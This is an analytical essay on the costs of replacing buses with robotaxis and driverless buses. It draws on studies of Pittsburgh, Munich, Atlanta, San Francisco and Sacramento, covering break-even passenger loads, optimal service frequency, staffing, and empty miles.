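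Zainal and Harper also leave out the cost of buying the cars, because they assume the agency would hire a robotaxi company. But the company would have to recover that cost in its prices. At $100,000 a car, the purchase adds about 23 cents per kilometre, which would reduce the $16 million to about $8.5 million.

The saving on buses is also doubtful. The $14.64 is an average that includes $12.86 a kilometre for labour. If a bus averages 20 kilometres an hour, the labour comes to $257 an hour, far more than a driver earns, so the figure must also cover mechanics, supervisors, managers and other staff. An agency that still runs every bus at rush hour will need most of those people and nearly as many drivers, though it could give some drivers shorter shifts.

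If the agency saves 60% of the average cost of the service it cuts, the benefit of replacing 41 routes falls to $12.5 million before counting empty miles and becomes a loss of about $8 million after counting them. With empty miles included, the agency must save at least 73% of its average cost to break even. Closing routes altogether would bring it closer to 73%, because it could sell buses and perhaps close a depot, but it would have to carry the rush-hour passengers some other way.

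The model also leaves out the value of passengers' time, which favours the buses, because people on the weakest routes often have long waits. If each trip took 15 minutes less and passengers valued their time at $20 an hour, the larger plan would produce another $9 million a year in benefits. But the ridership records probably make the cars look too cheap, because they date from 2022, when ridership was still recovering from the pandemic. If 20% more people ride now, the cars would cost almost $5 million more a year, while the buses would cost about the same.

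With all these changes, the 41-route plan could gain or lose several million dollars. The saving from the nine-route plan is much more certain. Even with empty miles included, and with the agency saving only 60% of the average bus cost, the net saving would still be nearly $1 million.

### The break-even load

The break-even load is the number of passengers above which a bus costs less per passenger than separate cars. It equals the bus's cost per kilometre divided by the car's cost per passenger-kilometre. At $14.64 for the bus and $1.117 for the car, the break-even load is about 13 passengers. If the car carries a rider for only 54% of the distance it drives, its cost per passenger-kilometre rises to $2.07 and the break-even load falls to 7.

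These figures are loads, meaning the number of people aboard at one time, averaged over the whole route, not the number who board. On Pittsburgh's 41 weakest routes, about 12 people boarded each off-peak bus. That is close to 13, but the load was only 4.2 because most rode only part of the way. On the nine weakest routes, about seven people boarded and the load was 2.35.

| Cost of a robotaxi per passenger-kilometre | Break-even load if the agency saves the full bus cost | Break-even load if it saves 60% |
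|---|---|---|
| $0.80, consultancy forecast for 2035 | 18 | 11 |
| $1.12, Pittsburgh study | 13 | 8 |
| $1.99, Tesla's average fare | 7 | 4 |
| $2.07, Pittsburgh study with empty miles | 7 | 4 |
| $3.67, Waymo's fare on medium-length rides | 4 | 2 |
| $5.72, Waymo's average fare | 3 | 2 |

The table's figures are for one passenger per car. If two people travel together, the cost per person halves and the break-even load doubles. That matters more for families on a weekend outing than for commuters.

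At the costs forecast for 2035, separate cars would be cheaper than a bus carrying 17 people, and so cheaper than the bus on many ordinary American routes. But the table holds the cost of the bus constant while the cost of the car falls, and by then the bus might not have a driver either. The figures also do not carry over directly to Europe or Asia. Hagenmaier and colleagues put robotaxi operating costs in China 30% to 50% lower than in the United States, but lower wages make buses cheaper to run there too. If both costs are lower by the same proportion, the break-even load is the same, and buses in a dense city are the better buy mainly because they carry more people.

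Zainal and Harper cite a 2020 study by Imhof and colleagues of replacing an entire regional bus network in a rural area with driverless vehicles. Fares covered only 57% of the cost of the buses, but would have exceeded the cost of the new service by 11%. The study left out congestion and health costs, which are probably small on rural roads.

Where there is no service to replace, robotaxis have to compete on cost with a new bus route. Whitmore (2024) compared ways of extending public transport to poorly served neighbourhoods in several American cities. Adding driverless vehicles cost about $168,000 per census block group, a small statistical neighbourhood, in Pittsburgh and $179,000 in Minneapolis–St. Paul. Where shuttles suited the area better, the average was $869,000. Under some conditions, an ordinary bus or train was cheapest.

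### The price at which the saving disappears

A city that hires a robotaxi company will pay the company's price for each trip, which may differ from what the trip costs the company. In the Pittsburgh study, replacing 41 bus routes saves money only if that price is below about $3.50 per kilometre ($5.60 a mile). The price charged to passengers or the city already covers the company's empty miles, so this threshold can be compared directly with current fares.

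At Tesla's average of $1.99 per kilometre, the city would gain about $25 million a year. At Waymo's average of $5.72, it would lose about $38 million. But the Pittsburgh trips average 9.5 kilometres, so Waymo's price for medium-length rides, $3.67 per kilometre, is a better match. At that price, the rides would cost the city only about $3.6 million more than the buses, which cost $59 million. These figures assume that the agency could save the buses' full average cost. If it could save only 60%, it would break even at $2.06 per kilometre, and only Tesla's fare is lower than that.

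On the nine weakest routes, the city could pay a much higher price and still save money. The limit is $6.23 per kilometre if the city saves the full cost of the buses, or $3.74 if it saves 60%. Even the lower limit is slightly above Waymo's fare for medium-length rides, but that fare is from the San Francisco area. A company might charge more in a spread-out suburb or less under a long contract.

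At current prices, though, a city could save more by hiring human drivers. Lyft's $3.14 per kilometre is below the $3.50 limit for all 41 routes, and its drivers already work in many places that robotaxis do not. Zainal and Harper cite a 2025 study by Shariat and colleagues, which found that ride-hailing was most suitable as a replacement on stretches with fewer than 1.2 passengers per stop and 3.56 per mile. Los Angeles County's app-based vans were costly, so switching to smaller vehicles does not always save money. An agency that pays by the trip does not pay for idle vehicles, and it can seek bids from both robotaxi companies and companies that use human drivers before it cancels the bus.

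## What changes when buses and trains lose their drivers too

The Pittsburgh comparison set driverless robotaxis against buses with drivers. If drivers account for 60% of a bus's cost and the agency no longer needs them, the bus costs $5.86 per kilometre instead of $14.64. The break-even load then falls from 13 passengers to about 5 at the Pittsburgh study's robotaxi price, and from 18 to about 7 at the price consultancies forecast for 2035. A route that carries 10 or 15 people at a time would therefore be cheaper to keep than to replace. Robotaxis would still be slightly cheaper on Pittsburgh's 41 weakest routes, where the average load was 4.2, but only if they drove no empty miles, because today's share of empty miles would lower the break-even load to 3.

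Those figures apply if the agency keeps running the same buses at the same times. It could probably do better with smaller buses that come more often.

### Why agencies run big buses

Cost figures support Templeton's argument that buses are big so that agencies can spread each driver's wage over many seats. *The economics of automated public transport* (Tirachini and Antoniou, 2020) estimates hourly costs for electric vehicles of five sizes in Munich. Dividing those costs by the number of places, including standing room, shows how much the driver affects the cost per place.

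| Vehicle | Places | Driver's share of cost | Cost per place per hour, with driver | Without driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 81% | €3.78 | €0.88 |
| Van | 8 | 77% | €2.50 | €0.74 |
| Minibus | 44 | 53% | €0.65 | €0.37 |
| Standard bus | 70 | 42% | €0.52 | €0.34 |
| Articulated bus | 110 | 34% | €0.41 | €0.31 |

With a driver, a place in a minibus costs about 26% more than a place in a standard bus. Without a driver, it costs only 8% more, even including the cost of self-driving equipment. A place in a car would still cost two and a half times as much as a place in a bus, and most cars travel mostly empty.

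The driver's share also varies between countries. Tirachini and Antoniou cite 40% to 70% for buses in Singapore and Australia, but only about a third in Santiago, Chile, where wages are lower. In Austin, Texas, it was about 45% of the bus agency's operating budget, according to Strong Towns' *The Potential of Autonomous Electric Buses* (2018). The 60% in the example above is therefore towards the high end.

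As Hörcher and Tirachini (2021) recount in *A review of public transport economics*, the economist Alan Walters claimed in 1982 that frequent minibuses could outperform standard 55-seat buses. Herbert Mohring, another economist, replied that this result depended mainly on paying minibus drivers a third of what bus drivers earned. Even at that wage, he found, the combined cost to passengers and operators was only slightly different. When other critics corrected Walters's calculation of waiting times, the best vehicle turned out to be roughly a standard American bus. Driverless minibuses would meet Mohring's objection about wages, but the correction to waiting times would still apply.

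### The square-root rule

Mohring had worked out in 1972 how often a bus should run. More buses cost the agency more but save passengers waiting time, and the best frequency is the one that makes the total of the two costs as small as possible. Let *C* be the cost of one run, *F* the number of runs an hour, *R* the number of riders an hour and *W* the value of an hour of waiting. The average wait is half the headway, or 1/(2*F*) hours, so:

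**Total cost per hour = C × F + (R × W) ÷ (2 × F)**

Adding one run an hour costs *C* and saves riders about *RW*/(2*F*²) worth of waiting. The agency should keep adding runs until the two are equal, which happens when:

**F = √(R × W ÷ 2C)**

The best frequency therefore rises with the square root of the ratio of riders to the cost of a run, so four times as many riders justify only twice as many buses.

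Suppose 160 people an hour use a route, a run costs $100, and riders value waiting time at $20 an hour. The formula gives four buses an hour, or one every 15 minutes. If drivers account for 60% of the cost, removing them cuts the cost of a run to $40. The best frequency then rises by a factor of 1.58, the square root of 2.5, so a bus comes every 9.5 minutes.

| | Buses an hour | Headway | Agency's cost per hour | Riders' waiting cost per hour | Total |
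|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drivers | 4 | 15 min | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| No drivers, same timetable | 4 | 15 min | $160 | $400 | $560 |
| No drivers, best timetable | 6.3 | 9.5 min | $253 | $253 | $506 |
| No drivers, same budget | 10 | 6 min | $400 | $160 | $560 |

An agency that keeps the whole saving and one that spends it all on extra buses do equally well by this measure. Under the best plan, which is in between, the agency spends 37% less than it used to and the average wait drops from 7.5 minutes to 4.7. Each bus then picks up about 25 people per run instead of 40, so it can be smaller.

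Real timetables come close to the square-root rule, which predicts 41% more buses for twice as many riders. Patwardhan, Erkol and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding controls the scaling of bus frequency with demand*, compared about 3,000 bus routes in 19 metropolitan areas worldwide. Among routes with the same journey time, twice as many riders went with 41% to 59% more buses in all but two of the cities. The researchers attribute the higher figures to crowding, because an extra bus on a full route also helps people who could not have boarded the last one. London and Toronto were near the top of the range, and Philadelphia was near the bottom.

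This pattern shows how agencies divide a budget between routes, so it is weaker evidence of what they would do if every run became cheaper. The best frequency would also rise less if crowding accounted for most of the waiting in Patwardhan and colleagues' model and buses stayed the same size. A 60% fall in the cost of a run would then raise it by only 36%, giving a headway of 11 minutes.

The value of more buses also depends on how good the service already is. By the same model, a 20% larger budget would save each passenger nearly five minutes of waiting a day in Boston, but only about one minute in Paris. Cheaper buses may therefore help riders more in many American cities than in places where buses already come every few minutes.

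### The Mohring effect

When a route gains riders, the agency can justify running it more often, which shortens everyone's wait (the Mohring effect). If the route in the example had 640 riders an hour instead of 160, the best frequency with drivers would be eight buses an hour. This would halve both the average wait, to under four minutes, and the agency's cost per rider, from $2.50 to $1.25.

The effect is one of the main arguments for subsidising public transport. On the original route, one more rider an hour justifies about $1.25 worth of extra service. That service saves each of the other 160 riders about 1.4 seconds, worth $1.25 in total, so the new rider imposes no net cost on everyone else. If the agency charged $2.50 to cover its average cost, it would deter people whose trips were worth making.

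In this simple version, the ideal fare is zero. But each passenger also delays the bus by boarding and takes up room, and models that include these effects usually give a fare above zero but below the average cost. Taxes to pay for the subsidy have costs of their own, and people who follow a timetable save less waiting time than people who turn up at random.

Removing drivers weakens the case for subsidy but does not eliminate it. The agency's cost per rider in the example falls from $2.50 to $1.58, so there is less to subsidise. In Tirachini and Antoniou's model of Munich, the best subsidy per trip falls by 55%. Hörcher and Tirachini note that a congestion charge would reduce it further, because part of the case for cheap public transport is that car users pay too little for busy roads.

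Waits for robotaxis also get shorter as ridership grows. If a district has four times as many idle robotaxis, the nearest one is on average about half as far away. Quadrupling the number of riders can therefore halve the wait for a robotaxi, just as it does for a bus. But the bus route needs only twice as many vehicles to halve the wait, while the robotaxi fleet needs nearly four times as many. With 1.4 people in each car, 160 riders an hour need about 114 car trips and 640 need about 457, not counting empty miles. The extra cars do no harm on quiet roads, but on busy ones they slow each other down and use up some of the time saved on pickups.

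### How much of the wage has to go

The headway in the worked example fell to 9.5 minutes because the example removed the driver's whole wage and kept the bus the same size. Tirachini and Antoniou let the agency choose the vehicle's size as well, and tested what happens if the agency still has to pay some staff. The table applies their results to a route with a bus every 15 minutes.

| Share of driver cost that remains | Best headway in Munich | Best headway in Santiago |
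|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 min | 10.0 min |
| 25% | 9.6 min | 11.7 min |
| 50% | 11.9 min | 13.2 min |
| 75% | 13.8 min | 14.6 min |

The gain in Munich is larger than in the earlier example, even though drivers make up only 42% of the cost of a standard bus there, because an agency can run twice as many buses with half as many places each. The total number of places stays the same, so the main extra cost is the part of each vehicle's cost that doesn't depend on its size, and most of that is the driver. Drivers in Santiago earn less than half as much as in Munich, so the agency there gains less by doing without them.

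Saving half the driver cost brings much less than half the benefit. The best fare in Munich falls by 15% to 31% if the whole cost disappears, but by only 1% to 9% if half of it remains. If driverless buses took twice as long to cover the route and the agency still paid half the driver cost, it would run fewer buses and charge higher fares than it did with drivers.

The model is less convincing on very busy routes because it leaves out queues. In Munich, a 12-passenger vehicle is the best choice for up to 300 riders an hour with drivers, and up to 2,500 without them. Carrying 2,500 would take about 115 vehicles an hour, or one every 31 seconds, and downtown bus lanes already have queues at 100 buses an hour. Small driverless buses therefore suit routes with moderate demand, but the busiest streets will still need big ones.

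Another model, *Adaptive Transit Design* (2021), found that an agency would also use some of the saving to bring service closer to people's homes. It combined a rail network with feeder buses that could follow fixed routes or come on request. Compared with fixed routes alone, this flexible plan cut the cost of passengers' walking by 27% with drivers and 35% without. The agency had to buy more vehicles, and its capital costs rose by 32% instead of 13%.

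### Driverless metros

Metros have the longest record of running without drivers. The first driverless line opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one, and the lines totalled 2,279 kilometres, or 11% of the world's metro network, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Their total length had grown by 75% in three years. Most of the driverless network is in Asia. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026) gives its length as about 1,000 kilometres in China and 120 in North America.

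*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* examined data from 23 lines and suggested that running trains with no staff aboard could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Wage savings were sometimes smaller because the remaining staff earned more. Driverless lines cost more to build, but two metros estimated that the investment would return 10% to 15% a year. The busiest driverless lines could run 42 trains an hour, and driverless lines also appeared to be more reliable, though the data were limited.

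Removing the driver should change a metro's timetable less than a bus's, because one metro driver already carries hundreds of people. If the driver were 20% of the cost of running a train, the best frequency under the square-root rule would rise by only 12%, cutting a five-minute gap between trains to about four and a half minutes. The larger benefit may be flexibility. RATP Dev, which operates driverless lines and has an interest in promoting them, points out that a driverless metro can run later or add trains for a big event without finding extra drivers.

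The saving is not guaranteed, though. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some metros still staff every train, for example to help passengers, even though the trains can run unattended. On London's Docklands Light Railway, the attendant also closes the doors.

### Driverless shuttles and the Atlanta study

There is much less experience with driverless buses on ordinary streets. The small shuttles that Tirachini and Antoniou described in 2019 had top speeds of 12 to 20 kilometres an hour, while Munich's buses averaged 18. Robotaxis have since shown that driverless vehicles can keep up with city traffic, so the low speed was probably a limit of the early technology. But a bus has to brake more gently than a car, because some of its passengers are standing.

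A June 2026 opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that removing staff costs would let agencies keep a 5 a.m. bus on a quiet suburban route. It points to driverless shuttles that connect rail stations with university campuses on short fixed routes along Atlanta's BeltLine, and to trials in Oslo and Geneva of vehicles that come on request. The argument is plausible, but the piece gives no costs, speeds or passenger numbers for these services, so they show that agencies are trying the idea but not yet that it saves money.

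*The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (Lu, Santanam and colleagues, 2026) simulates driverless shuttles using records from a 2022 pilot in which Atlanta's transit agency, MARTA, ran shuttles on request to and from bus stops and rail stations. On the pilot's busiest day, six shuttles carried 89 people in West Atlanta and four carried 43 in Belvedere.

In the simulation, driverless shuttles responded to requests at once, while the pilot's drivers had taken 43 seconds on average when parked. The shuttles could also change course between stops for a new passenger, which MARTA did not let drivers do because it would distract them. Average waits of six to ten minutes became slightly shorter. With six shuttles in West Atlanta, the distance driven empty fell by 26%, from 285 kilometres to 211. With four in Belvedere, it fell by 6%, or by 24% when there were three times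 as many trips.

The study shows no saving from removing drivers because Lu and colleagues assumed that labour would cost the same. They note that operators of driverless shuttles often keep an attendant on board and employ staff to watch the vehicles remotely. The hourly costs are also illustrative. At $35 to $50 per shuttle-hour for a driven minivan, the cost per user was about $26 to $76 at the pilot's demand, depending on the area and the number of shuttles. With three times as many trips, it was about $8 to $27.

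In their tables for six shuttles in West Atlanta, halving the hourly cost from $40 to $20 cuts the cost per user from $35.06 to $17.53. Tripling demand at $40 an hour cuts it to $11.56. Tripling demand would therefore save more per user than eliminating the cost of drivers, if that many people used the service.

But part of that saving comes from worse service. At the pilot's demand, 95% of passengers in West Atlanta waited less than 15 minutes. When demand tripled and the fleet hardly grew, the 95th-percentile wait rose to 37 minutes there and 53 in Belvedere. The underlying problem was that each shuttle in West Atlanta carried just over one person an hour. Where demand is that low, an agency would do better to pay for individual rides, even at Waymo's average San Francisco fare of $19.69.

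### The staff who stay

A bus driver also helps people aboard, answers questions, discourages fare evasion and is there if something goes wrong. These duties matter more on a bus than in a robotaxi, because passengers share the bus with strangers. A US transit executive told RATP Dev that some people in the country feel unsafe on driverless metros because no staff are present.

Unpaid fares are the easiest of these problems to price. Rebel Group's *5 insights on Automated transport* estimates that 5% to 15% more passengers would ride without paying, but that the savings would still be five to seven times the lost revenue. That assumes fares cover half the cost of the service. In Atlanta, they covered 12% in 2022, so losing a tenth of them would cost the agency just over 1% of its operating budget.

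Passengers still need staff for security and help, but not necessarily on every bus. Rebel Group assumes one remote operator for every five buses, which would cost 20% as much as drivers if operators earned the same wage. One attendant for every four buses, moving between them, would add another 25%. Under Tirachini and Antoniou's formula for Munich, buses that came every 15 minutes could then come about every 11.5 minutes. If an attendant rode on every bus for a driver's wage, the agency would save nothing.

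Unions and politicians may insist on that. New York's legislature, with only two votes against, passed a bill requiring at least two crew members on every subway train. The bill's stated reason was passenger safety in emergencies. Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question* argues that there is little or no evidence that a second person makes trains safer. Only 6% of more than 400 lines worldwide had two crew members, according to Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*, but a second person might still help in an evacuation.

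New York could save more than $440 million a year by running its subway trains with one crew member instead of two, according to the head of a budget watchdog quoted in the Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*. That is about four-fifths of what the city's congestion charge raised in its first year, and it could pay for more frequent trains.

He expected the saving to come gradually, as conductors retired or moved to other jobs. Bus agencies could avoid layoffs in the same way. Streetsblog USA reports that one in four transit workers worldwide is likely to retire by 2035. If drivers left only through retirement, at that rate, three-quarters of the driver cost would remain in 2035, and the best headway on Munich's 15-minute route would be 13.8 minutes. Agencies that already have too few drivers could use driverless buses to add service sooner,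 without replacing any current drivers.

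## Owning or hailing, empty miles and extra travel

The cost comparisons so far have assumed that people hail self-driving cars, but many households may prefer to buy one. Owners pay thousands of dollars a year however little they drive, but very little for each extra trip. Robotaxi passengers pay only when they ride, through fares that have to cover all the car's costs, including the miles it drives empty. The same car can therefore affect traffic and public transport very differently depending on who owns it.

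### When owning is cheaper

Owning suits people who drive a lot, and hailing suits people who drive little. The two cost the same at this mileage:

**Break-even miles per year = yearly fixed cost of owning ÷ (fare per mile − running cost per mile)**

The American motoring organisation AAA estimates the cost of a new car driven 15,000 miles a year. Bradley and Myhre-Nunes's *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?* gives AAA's 2026 averages as $8,506 a year for depreciation, insurance, loan interest, taxes and registration, plus 29 cents a mile for fuel, maintenance and tyres. But part of the depreciation depends on mileage. The tables in AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025) imply that this part is about 8 cents a mile, or $1,200 a year. Counting it as a running cost gives a fixed cost of about $7,300 a year and a running cost of about 37 cents a mile.

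The table applies the formula to the San Francisco fares and the cost estimates given earlier. For comparison, it includes an older car assumed to cost $3,000 a year plus 40 cents a mile.

| Fare per mile | Basis | Break-even miles a year, new car | Older car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.21 | Waymo's average fare | 830 | 340 |
| $5.91 | Waymo's fare on medium-length rides | 1,300 | 540 |
| $3.20 | Tesla's average fare | 2,600 | 1,100 |
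| $2.19 | Estimated cost of running a Waymo, per mile with a rider | 4,000 | 1,700 |
| $1.30 | Consultancy forecast for 2035 | 7,800 | 3,300 |

At today's fares, replacing a car with robotaxis saves money only if the owner hardly uses it. Someone who drives a new car 15,000 miles a year would save only if the fare fell below 86 cents a mile. A household's second car is more likely to be worth replacing, especially where parking is expensive. At Tesla's fare, robotaxis are cheaper than owning a car driven less than 2,600 miles a year, or 3,400 if the car needs a $200-a-month garage. A private self-driving car would also cost more than an ordinary one. If the equipment added $1,000 a year, robotaxis at $1.30 a mile would be cheaper for anyone driving less than 8,900 miles a year, up from 7,800.

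Public transport also makes it easier to give up a car. Suppose someone drives 6,000 miles a year, and trains could cover 4,000 of those miles for $1,000. Owning a new car costs about $9,500 a year, and taking robotaxis everywhere at Tesla's fare would cost $19,200. Taking the train where possible and a robotaxi for the other 2,000 miles would cost $7,400. If a city closed its trains because robotaxis had arrived, more of its residents might therefore buy cars.

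### The price of one more trip

Once someone has bought a car, its fixed cost no longer affects the choice between driving and taking the bus. A five-mile trip into town costs the owner $1.85, less than a $2.50 bus fare. The same trip by robotaxi would cost $6.50 at the fare forecast for 2035, or $16 at Tesla's current average. At either price, a person without a car might take the bus, while the owner would save money by using the car.

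Many owners probably notice only the fuel, which costs 17.3 cents a mile on average, or 87 cents for the trip. Electric cars strengthen this effect because they cost more to own but less to drive. According to Greenwich Free Press' *AAA*, a medium-sized electric saloon costs $3,080 a year more than a petrol one, but its fuel costs less than 5 cents a mile, compared with about 15 for the petrol car.

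Owners can reasonably ignore the fixed cost of a car, since staying at home would not get that money back. But they also ignore the delay they cause others, as do robotaxi passengers. A robotaxi fare that includes the cost of the car still discourages some trips that an owner would take.

### Peak demand and the size of the fleet

A robotaxi can serve several households in a day, so a fleet should need fewer cars than the households would own. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2014 simulation by Fagnant and Kockelman in which about a tenth as many cars served the same trips, with 10% more driving. But most people want to travel at similar times, and one car cannot take two commuters to different places at 8 a.m.

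Figures for San Francisco suggest that sharing would save fewer cars on commutes. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) uses data from the county's travel model, which has about 86,000 car trips to downtown on a weekday in 2015. About 8,150 trips an hour begin between 6 and 9 a.m., compared with 5,300 an hour in the middle of the day and 1,000 an hour in the evening and at night. The average trip is 18.3 kilometres (11 miles).

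At 40 kilometres an hour, a robotaxi would take 27 minutes to bring a commuter downtown and another 27 to go back for the next. Serving the morning peak would take about 7,500 robotaxis. About 30,000 private cars are parked downtown at the busiest time, so each robotaxi would replace about four of them. If traffic moved at 20 kilometres an hour, each would replace only two. Pooled rides and staggered working hours would allow each robotaxi to replace more cars. So would trains and buses, by reducing the number of commuters the fleet has to carry at its busiest time.

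A smaller fleet does not necessarily mean less traffic, because replacing four cars that are usually parked with one that drives all day frees a lot of parking space but can increase the total miles driven. The fleet's operator also has to find somewhere to put thousands of idle cars after the morning peak.

### Parking, going home or circling

Parking fees are often the main cost of driving into a city centre. Millard-Ball cites a study of Portland, Oregon, in which a fee of $6 a day reduced the share of people driving alone from 62% to 46%. A self-driving car can drop off its owner and avoid the fee by parking free elsewhere, going home, or driving around until the owner calls it back.

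Millard-Ball calculated the cheapest choice for each of the 86,000 trips. Driving an electric car cost 13 cents a kilometre, so the round trip from the Ferry Building to a typical free space 5.6 kilometres away cost $1.46. Circling cost less per hour at lower speeds, because a slower car uses less energy and wears out less in that time. In a traffic simulation, each waiting car turned at every junction onto the street with the slowest traffic, within limits meant to prevent gridlock. Fewer than 4,000 cars were enough to slow them all to below 2 kilometres an hour, at which circling cost 48 cents an hour. Drivers who paid for parking paid an average of $2.94.

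| Cheapest choice | Share of trips | Average cost per trip | Extra distance per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using a free space | 39% | $0 | 0 km |
| Find free street parking elsewhere | 13% | $1.34 | 10.3 km |
| Go home | 8% | $0.65 | 5.0 km |
| Circle | 40% | $0.64 | 2.7 km |

Going home was rarely the cheapest option because most owners lived too far away. Across all trips, the average cost of parking or avoiding it fell by 90%, from $4.66 to 48 cents. Millard-Ball then applied a standard estimate that a 10% rise in parking prices reduces trips by about 3%. By that estimate, the lower cost would nearly double car trips to downtown. The extra driving between drop-off and pickup would add 8%, for a total increase of 106%.

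The result holds even if cars don't seek out traffic jams. If they circled at the normal downtown speed of 14 kilometres an hour, circling would cost $1.98 an hour and only 6% of cars would do it. Most of the others would drive to free parking spaces, and total travel would still rise by 112%.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how drivers respond to price, and ranges from 65% to 145% under other plausible responses. Researchers measured those responses for ordinary price changes, so the responses may not hold for a 90% cut. The estimate also leaves out the congestion that twice as many cars would cause, and garages would probably cut their prices to keep customers. Millard-Ball calls the figures an illustration rather than a prediction. Still, they show a weakness in parking fees that could matter even more in cities such as Paris and Seoul, where parking in the centre costs tens of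 dollars a day.

Free parking at the edge of downtown would reduce circling but encourage more people to come by car. Millard-Ball would instead charge cars for the time they spend on the street, whether moving or parked. If a garage costs $4 an hour and circling costs 48 cents an hour, a charge of $3.52 an hour would make circling cost as much as the garage. A second charge, based on distance or energy, would cover harms such as pollution.

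A robotaxi passenger never pays for parking either, but the company has some reason to keep its empty cars from circling. Fakhrmoosavi (2023) describes a model of ride-hailing in San Francisco that matched waiting cars with garages as well as with passengers. In the model, making the cars park raised demand by 5% and revenue by 22%. A company with a large share of the traffic would slow its own customers if it filled the streets with empty cars, although a small company would have less reason to care.

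### Waymo's miles in California

California requires robotaxi companies to report how far their cars drive with and without passengers. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (May 2026) analyses the first 29 months of Waymo's commercial service there, from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars drove 86.3 million miles and carried 19.3 million passengers on 13.8 million trips, or about 1.4 passengers a trip. They had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of their miles.

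Multiplying 0.536 by 1.4 gives the load of about 0.75 used earlier for a lane of robotaxis, if groups travel about as far as people riding alone. At that load, a Waymo drives four vehicle-miles for every three passenger-miles. If the same passengers had driven themselves in the same groups, they would have needed only about 2.1 vehicle-miles. The robotaxis therefore drove 87% farther than private cars would have, before counting any time the private cars spent looking for parking. (The gap is smaller if the alternative was a lift from a parent or friend who then drove home alone.)

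The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% in mid-2025, then levelled off. By the end of 2025, the average car waited about 18 minutes between trips, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8. A bigger fleet put cars closer to the next passenger, which steadily reduced the miles they drove to pickups, but the miles they drove while waiting for a request fluctuated without a clear trend.

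Abdelhalim told Streetsblog that some of robotaxis' empty driving comes from sending them out from depots (Smith, 2026, *Why, Robot*). Human ride-hailing drivers start from home, so they are already spread around the city. Abdelhalim cited an earlier study that found ride-hailing cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. Robotaxis have so far done no better, even though one company controls each fleet.

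The share of miles driven with a passenger reached about 59% in the second quarter of 2026, slightly above the earlier plateau, then fell to 52% in the third. Hubbard reports that the miles cars drove with no ride assigned grew by 50% in three months. By his totals, empty miles per ride rose from about 2.8 to 3.9. At 1.4 passengers a trip, the average load across all miles, including empty ones, fell to 0.73 passengers.

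Hubbard suggests three possible causes: Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained passengers, it may have been preparing new areas, or it may have positioned its cars badly while freeway service was only partly back. The first two would fade as demand caught up, so one bad quarter does not prove that the service is becoming permanently less efficient. But a company that keeps expanding may always have some cars in places where few people use them yet, and those cars also need staff. Waymo's remote workers helped its cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so help increased with miles driven rather than with rides.

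Waymo's solution, according to Fleisher, is for cities to let its cars wait at the kerb. If empty miles fell by 60% from their third-quarter level, the cut she cited, 27% of miles would still be empty and the average load would rise to about 1.02 people. That would be a big improvement, but the load would be about the same as in a private car with only its driver.

### Two experiments with chauffeurs

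Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for 60 hours in one week to find out what people would do with a self-driving car of their own. The chauffeur drove the participant's own car, took children and friends where they wanted to go, and ran errands alone. The researchers tracked travel during that week and the weeks before and after.

Total driving rose by 83%. Participants made 58% more car trips, 88% more trips after 6 p.m. and 91% more trips longer than 20 miles. The chauffeur was alone in the car for 21% of the added miles. One retired woman had expected to be a poor subject because she rarely left her neighbourhood, but her car travel more than tripled. She first attributed this to novelty, then said she had wanted to make some of the longer trips for a while.

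*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, larger experiment in the Sacramento area, run between August 2019 and March 2020. The researchers gave 34 households a chauffeur for one week and nine households a chauffeur for two weeks, again for 60 hours a week. They paid the chauffeur, and the households paid for fuel, tolls and parking as usual. Phones and devices in the cars recorded trips, and the researchers also had data on a week of each household's travel from a 2018 survey.

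Driving rose by 60% on average, or by 33% excluding empty trips, in which the chauffeur was alone. The number of trips rose by 25%. Empty trips made up 85% of the added trips and 47.5% of the added distance. Most of the empty miles came from going to pick someone up or returning home, often to avoid paying for parking in downtown Sacramento. Errands and shopping accounted for only 17% of the empty miles.

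The increase varied widely around the average. Driving rose by 121% among older participants but only 18% in families with children, whose schedules left less room for extra trips. It doubled in households that had often walked, cycled or used public transport, but rose by 27% in those that had depended on cars. In one household, a person with a disability who could not drive had relied on public transport. The chauffeur halved that person's one-hour commute, and the household drove eight times as far as before.

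Public transport trips fell by 71%, ride-hailing trips by 58%, bicycle trips by 37% and walks by 13%. The 71% figure is uncertain because only nine of the 43 households had used public transport, and it had accounted for only 2% of trips. Most of those trips were commutes or long journeys, such as the 90 miles to San Francisco. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in New York or London, where many people take the train several times a day.

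A week with a chauffeur is also an imperfect imitation of owning a self-driving car. Some participants clearly took full advantage of the chauffeur, including one who sent theirs on a 45-mile round trip to collect food. About a third said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week. Harb and colleagues found no significant difference between the ordinary weeks and the earlier survey week, but a modest shift could easily go undetected in a sample of 43 households. Without trips longer than 25 miles, the increase in driving falls from 60% to 47%. Six of the nine households that had a second chauffeur week drove less in it than in the first.

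Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low. Half the participants said the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and 70% thought they would have used a real self-driving car more. They had to book the 60 hours in advance, which discouraged spontaneous trips. The experiment excluded households without a car, which might have gained the most new travel.

The participants were unlike most of the region's residents. The researchers invited 862 households and recruited 50, seven of which lost their place when the pandemic began. About 88% of participants had a degree, compared with 29% of the region's population, and two-thirds said they could not wait for self-driving cars. People like them will probably buy such cars first. The study's 43 chauffeured cars were also too few to slow Sacramento's traffic. Hundreds of thousands of self-driving cars could slow it,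 and the delays would discourage some of the extra trips.

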